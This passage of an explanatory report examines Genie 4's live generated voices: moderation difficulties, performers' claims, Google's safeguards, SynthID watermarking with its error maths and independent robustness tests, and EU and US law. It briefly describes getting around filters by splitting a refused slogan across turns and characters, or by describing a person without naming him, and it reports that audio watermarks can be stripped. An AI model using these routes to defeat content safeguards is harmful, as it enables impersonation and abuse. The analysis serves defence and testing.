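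It is unclear whether this works better than an ordinary video. A fair experiment would give the old woman's words to different groups as text, a recording, a video or an explorable world, then measure their opinions of the mayor a month later. No such study of Genie 4 has appeared.

### Why live speech is hard to moderate

In a live world, a filter can't check a whole sentence before the user hears any of it, because the user hears the beginning before the model has generated the end. With a finished clip, the service can run the filter first and withhold the whole clip if it finds something harmful, even in the last second.

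Suppose a character says "You should take all of these tablets back to the pharmacy." At 150 words a minute, the sentence lasts 4.4 seconds, and the user hears "You should take all of these tablets" in the first 2.8 seconds. If the filter stops the character there, it cuts off good advice, but if it waits and the next word is "tonight", the user hears the whole dangerous instruction.

The service could delay all sound by five seconds, as live radio stations do to remove swearing. Radio listeners don't notice the delay because they aren't part of the conversation. In a generated world, every reply, footstep and slamming door would come five seconds late. Delaying only the speech would keep the other sounds on time, but replies would still be late and would no longer match the characters' lips.

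Generated speech is harder to moderate live than images because its meaning builds up over several seconds. Moderators have to check images live even in a world without sound, but a single frame is often enough to recognise nudity or gore, and a fast filter could block that frame before it reaches the screen.

Checking the words as text would be faster if a language model writes each line before the character speaks it, because the filter could read the whole sentence about the tablets in advance. Google hasn't disclosed whether Genie 4 works this way. A script also leaves out part of what the user hears. "I know where you live" can be friendly or threatening depending on the tone, and the model might generate a background voice that was never in the script.

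Checking small pieces of sound as they appear creates another difficulty. Suppose a filter checks every half second of sound and wrongly blocks one harmless piece in a thousand. A one-minute session contains 120 pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false interruption is

$$1 - 0.999^{120} \approx 11\%$$

A filter with the same error rate would wrongly block only 0.1% of harmless clips if it checked each clip once, after it was finished. Making the live filter less strict would reduce interruptions but let more harmful speech through.

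Users can also change their requests during a session to get around a refusal. If a character refuses to recite a racist slogan, the user can ask for the first word, then have a second character say the next. Each request looks harmless on its own, so the filter has to check the whole conversation. Someone using a model that generates finished clips can split up a slogan too, but has to wait for each clip and join them afterwards.

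Hadsell and colleagues write that Genie 4 has "strict safety guardrails" but don't explain how any filter handles live speech. The difficulties described here are common to live generation, so they probably apply to Genie 4. However, there are no public figures on how often harmful speech gets through or how often Google's filters interrupt harmless conversation.

### Claims of performers and musicians

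Actors and musicians object that developers train models on their recordings without asking or paying them, and that the models can then produce voices and music that compete with theirs. With Genie 4, both objections also apply to games and interactive film.

Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike against major game companies over AI in July 2024, before Genie 4 existed. The contract they approved a year later requires a performer's consent before a company uses AI to replicate their voice. This protects actors from being copied much more than from being replaced, because a generated market seller can speak thousands of lines in a voice that isn't any particular person's.

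It can be hard to tell whether a generated voice copies a real person's. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her, after she had declined an offer to provide one. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said another actress had recorded it in her own natural voice. OpenAI could at least point to a recording session. If a Genie 4 character sounds like a working actor, the resemblance might come from that actor's recordings, from many similar voices or from chance, and the actor has no practical way to find out.

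Singers could lose more than the sound of their voices to cloning. *When voices can be cloned*, a 2026 paper on how cloning affects singers' identity and confidence in their work, distinguishes a singer's timbre from vibrato, phrasing and expressive timing. A clone can reproduce the timbre without the other three. This is more reassuring for a soloist whose audience comes for the phrasing than for a session musician who records background music for games, where buyers may not care about a recognisable style.

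In June 2024, the three largest record companies sued the developers of the music generators Suno and Udio, arguing that they had copied recordings on a huge scale to train a competing product. The developers argued that this was fair use because the models learn general patterns and produce new songs. Some of the companies have since settled and agreed licences.

Part of the disagreement is about how to value one person's contribution. NaturalSpeech 2, which can generate speech and singing, was trained on 44,000 hours of recordings, according to *When voices can be cloned*. A singer who supplied ten of those hours would have contributed about 0.02% of the total. If the developer shared $1 million in proportion, the singer would receive about $230. Developers can say, probably correctly, that no single recording matters much, but performers can correctly answer that the model would not exist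 without all of them together and that it competes with all of them. Paying per hour of training data therefore seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, even if developers agree to it.

Google has not identified the recordings used to train Genie 4, so the public can't tell whose work the model uses. In one demonstration, a man on a misty lake plays a real instrument in a style that real musicians developed, but viewers can't tell whether the model learned it from licensed albums, uploaded videos or both.

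## What safeguards apply to generated voices, and how well do they work?

Before releasing Genie 4, Google held back Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in a video, a restriction it announced in the May 2026 model card. Google was similarly cautious about editing a video's audio in general, saying in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was still testing how to offer this responsibly.

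### Does the restriction still stand?

The restriction on speech editing probably still applies, at least for developers. Searches up to early December 2026 found no announcement that Google had lifted it. Vercel, a company that resells access to AI models, lists voice editing as unsupported in the preview version of Omni Flash. For version 1.1, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists audio as "Not supported", and Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a developer page last updated in August, lists only text, images and video as inputs. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) introduced the next version on 5 November. Its summary mentions 15-second clips, better consistency and lower prices, but not speech editing.

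One hint to the contrary is a post about Vids, Google's video editor for offices, in which Google Cloud suggests using Omni to keep videos up to date by "revising voiceovers". But replacing a narrator's track is different from changing the words of someone on camera, and the narrator may already be synthetic.

### Proving that a voice is your own

Users who want their own voice in an Omni video can create an avatar, a digital copy of their face and voice. They first have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Android Authority adds that they must look into the camera and move their head.

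The numbers make it harder to enrol someone else from an old recording, such as a podcast, because it probably won't show that person reading those numbers into a phone camera. The check works best if the numbers change every time, but Google's help page doesn't specify whether they do. A good enough voice clone could also say the numbers, so the check depends partly on Google's ability to recognise synthetic speech. No published tests of the enrolment process were found.

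Google requires the account owner to make the avatar recording and to be at least 18, according to its help page *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. Avatars work only in English and are not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users can delete their recordings from Google's systems, but videos they have already published stay online. Avatars in Google Vids may also show only the account holder, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*.

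### How these rules relate to Genie 4

Google doesn't seem to have explained whether either rule applies to Genie 4's dialogue. Google writes on the model page that Genie 4's guardrails are consistent with the safety policies for its other models, but doesn't mention real people's voices.

Taken literally, the Omni restriction doesn't cover Genie 4, which creates new scenes instead of editing existing footage. The avatar rule covers voices that users record, and Genie 4 has no known way to receive such recordings. The developer version accepts text and reference images but no live audio or video, according to ifeng Tech's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese report on the API launch. A scammer therefore can't give it the grandson's voicemail greeting to copy.

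The absence of this feature may prevent more voice cloning than any rule Google has published, but it could be a technical limit that a later version removes. Omni accepted voice references when it launched in May, according to PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video by just talking*, so Google has already built something similar.

Reference images leave a gap in these safeguards, because a user could upload a photograph of a mayor and type that he admits taking a bribe. Even in a generic voice, the result would attribute invented words to a real person, which is the danger the Omni restriction is meant to reduce. Genie 4's filters may well reject such a photograph or request, but nobody seems to have published a test.

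### How an audio watermark works

Google's main safeguard after generation is SynthID, its imperceptible watermark. Google says on the model page that all of Genie 4's video and audio will include it.

An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that is too faint to hear but that software can detect. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman et al., 2024) describes a well-documented example, Meta's AudioSeal. One network, the embedder, takes a recording $s$ and produces a very quiet signal $\delta$ of the same length. The published recording is $s+\delta$.

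A second network, the detector, learns to tell marked recordings from unmarked ones. During training, the software distorts the recordings at random, for example by compressing them or adding noise. In simplified form, the two networks learn together to reduce

$$L = a\,L_{\text{audible}}(s,\,s+\delta) + b\,L_{\text{detect}}(T(s+\delta),\,T(s))$$

Here $T$ is the random distortion, the first term measures how noticeable the watermark is, the second measures the detector's mistakes, and $a$ and $b$ set their relative importance. A louder watermark is easier to detect but easier to hear, so training balances the two. AudioSeal's detector gives a result for each of the 16,000 samples in each second of audio, so it can find one synthetic phrase in a longer genuine recording.

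Google has published technical papers on SynthID for text and for images, but there seems to be no equivalent for audio. When Google DeepMind introduced the audio version in 2023, it said that SynthID converts the sound into a spectrogram, adds the watermark there and converts the result back into a waveform. It also said the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

Embedding a watermark is harder in a live world than in a finished clip because the software has to do it within the world's response time. Genie 4 responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, according to ifeng Tech, which cites Unite.AI's account of Google's developer guide. The watermark also has to be detectable in short excerpts, because someone may publish only the three seconds in which a character says something damaging.

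Google says users can check a video for SynthID in the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome and Google Search. When Google added video checks to the Gemini app in December 2025, the app accepted files of up to 90 seconds, long enough for a whole one-minute Genie 4 session, and reported separately on the sound and the pictures. The check doesn't help someone who gets a scam phone call, because they have no file to upload and the call probably wouldn't contain Google's watermark anyway.

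### False alarms

Every detector needs a threshold, and the choice affects both kinds of mistake. Suppose a watermark carries 16 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the detector compares the bits it reads with the expected ones. In an unmarked recording, each bit matches by chance half the time. If the detector requires at least 13 matches, the probability of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{2^{16}}\sum_{k=13}^{16}\binom{16}{k} = \frac{697}{65{,}536} \approx 1.06\%$$

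Suppose also that compression changes each bit of a real watermark with a probability of 10%. Stricter thresholds then have these effects:

| Matches required | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged | Damaged watermarks found |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 1.06% | 93% |
| 14 of 16 | 0.21% | 79% |
| 16 of 16 | 0.0015% | 19% |

These figures are for an invented watermark with independent errors. No error rates for SynthID on audio turned up.

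A detector with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 10 of every 1,000 genuine clips it checks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many clips are fake. If a batch of 1,000 genuine clips also contains 20 watermarked fakes and the detector finds 19, it flags 29 clips, about a third of which are genuine. One of those genuine clips might be a recording of a politician asking for a bribe, and the politician could then cite the detector as proof that the recording is fake.

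Checking a long recording in pieces raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does for live speech filters. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of one-second pieces, a genuine one-minute recording has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. The detector can avoid this by using a stricter threshold for each piece or by combining the evidence from the whole recording.

A missing watermark proves very little, because SynthID can't identify speech from a generator that doesn't use it, and damage may have made the mark unreadable. A correct detection can also mislead. If someone uses Omni to replace the background of a genuine interview, the video gets a watermark even though every word in it is real.

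### What independent tests found

Independent tests suggest that audio watermarks survive many ordinary changes but not all of them, and that a determined person can often remove them. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues reproduced nine watermarking methods and tested them against 22 types of change, including ordinary signal processing, physical distortion such as that from recording a loudspeaker with a microphone, and processing by AI models. None of the methods survived all 22 types.

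*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer et al., 2025) tested four methods on speech, music and environmental sounds, which are closer to the mixture in a Genie 4 world than speech alone. Compression by neural networks did the most damage, even to methods trained to withstand it. These networks rebuild the sound from latents, which don't need to preserve the inaudible details that contain the watermark. Training on distorted recordings generally helped, but not always enough.

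The third test concerned deliberate removal. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly et al., 2025) found that leading speech watermarks could be removed with little loss of quality and without knowing how they worked. The paper attributes this to a design that most methods share, in which software adds the mark to the fine detail of a finished recording instead of making it part of the speech itself.

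These results don't establish how well SynthID works, because Wen and colleagues used methods with open-source code and Google has not released the code for SynthID's audio watermark. Secrecy makes the watermark harder for attackers to study, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Google's claims. Until someone publishes an independent test, it is safest to assume that SynthID can identify many clips that people share carelessly, but that a clip with no detectable watermark could still be the work of a skilled forger.

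### Filters and red teaming

Filters are meant to stop harmful speech before anyone hears it. A prompt filter can reject a request for "the mayor's voice", but a user can instead describe the mayor without naming him, for example as a hoarse man of 60 with a local accent. Blocking that description would also block many innocent requests.

An output filter could compare each generated voice with a list of protected voices. Suppose the list has 10,000 voices and each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching an invented voice. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the filter would block most of the harmless characters. A shorter list would cause fewer false matches, but it would probably protect celebrities and leave out the grandson. A filter also can't detect whether a user has permission, because an actor's voice sounds the same whether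 she licensed it to a game studio or someone stole it.

Google says Omni Flash has "advanced production filters" but gives no error rates for them. It also describes *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Specialists from outside the development team did some of this by hand, and automated systems tested the model on a larger scale. The card gives no results from these tests, such as how often a tester got the model to imitate a real person.

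Google says even less about how it tested Genie 4. The model page mentions only internal evaluations for harmful or malicious content. Tests designed for finished clips would miss some of the risks, because a live user can reach a forbidden result through a series of harmless requests. Testers would need to play whole sessions in which, for example, they change the weather, introduce a second character, return to the first, and only then ask for a voice imitation. Results from such sessions would be much better evidence that the safeguards work than Google's statement that it ran evaluations.

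### Staged access and price

Google's staged release let testers report problems while few people had access. But Google chose the testers, and they had a reason to follow its rules, so they were a poor sample of future users. The wider release came only about three weeks after the launch, which left little time to fix anything difficult.

ifeng Tech reports that the API has no free version. It lists three paid levels, ranging from two sessions at once and 50 requests a day to 10 sessions and 1,000 requests. Video with sound costs about $6.05 a minute, more than a month of the basic voice-cloning subscription that Barrington and colleagues described. These limits probably exist mainly because the model is expensive to run, but they also discourage mass misuse, though they would not stop someone who needs only one convincing clip.

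### The EU's marking and disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains three duties that matter for a live simulation.

| Who has the duty | What the law requires | Example in a live world |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a system that talks with people | Tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | A language-learning app tells its pupils that the station inspector is artificial |
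| The provider of a system that generates sound, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial | Every stretch of picture and sound carries a mark |
| A person or organisation that uses the system to make a deepfake | Disclose that the content is artificial | A campaign labels a generated scene with a real mayor |

The EU's Digital Omnibus amendment, which came into force in July 2026, gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Omni Flash, released in May, could benefit from this delay. Genie 4 came out in October, so if Google offers it in the EU, the duty has applied from the start, even if Google runs the model in American data centres, as it does for the API. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

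The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification matters because, given the test results above, no provider could promise a mark that survives everything. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, from December 2025, called for combining several methods, such as a watermark and *metadata* (information stored in the file). But a live stream has no finished file until someone records it, and a user's screen recorder won't necessarily keep the provider's metadata. Genie 4's compliance would therefore depend heavily on the watermark.

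The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An invented market seller doesn't resemble anyone in particular, so she would usually fall outside the definition. A realistic copy of a street from Street View might fall within it, even if all the people in it are invented.

People must receive the disclosure by the time they first see or hear the content. For live video, the draft code proposed a warning at the start and an icon that stays on the screen where feasible. An icon suits a visual world better than a repeated spoken warning, which would interrupt the conversation. But someone can crop out the icon or publish only the sound. The disclosure may be less prominent for obviously artistic or fictional works.

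The duty to label deepfakes doesn't cover purely personal, non-professional use. A teenager who fakes a classmate's confession for a group chat might not have to label it, although other laws, such as defamation law, could still apply. The provider's marking duty applies whoever the user is.

### Voice rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that gives people control over copies of their voice. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create such a right, but there is no sign that it has passed. Existing federal rules cover particular uses:

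- **Automated calls.** In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. Exploring a Genie 4 world isn't a phone call, but playing its dialogue in an automated call would be covered.
- **Intimate images.** The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images of real people, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to pictures and video, so a cloned voice alone is outside it.

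State laws offer more protection, but they vary. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice readily identifiable as a particular person's, even if it is simulated. It also covers companies that distribute tools whose primary purpose is to copy people without permission. Genie 4's primary purpose is to generate worlds, so that part of the law probably doesn't apply to Google. A user who publishes a world with a recognisable singer in it could still be liable.

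A federal appeals court recognised a related right under California law in 1988, when Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford. Ford's advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her after she declined to sing in a commercial. The court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful. The ruling would help a famous singer if an advertiser typed her name into Genie 4, but it would be much less useful if the resemblance was accidental or the singer was unknown.

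In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued a voice generation company for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under New York's likeness and consumer protection laws continue. The decision suggests that state law can give performers a claim where federal law doesn't.

California also has a marking law, the AI Transparency Act. The legislature moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The law requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as technically feasible. Providers of live simulations might have to repeat this information throughout the stream so that a short clip still contains it.

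It is unclear whether this law covers Genie 4. The law applies to systems with more than a million monthly users, and Google hasn't published a figure for Genie 4. So far, only developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can use it. The law's exemption for services that offer only games or interactive experiences not made by users wouldn't apply, because Genie 4's users create the worlds.

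To use any of these laws, performers first have to find out that a character sounded like them. According to ifeng Tech, nobody can reopen a Genie 4 world after its session ends, so unless someone recorded the session, a performer may have no copy of the voice to show a court. If there is a recording, the watermark can help show that Google's model generated the voice, but not whose voice the model imitated.
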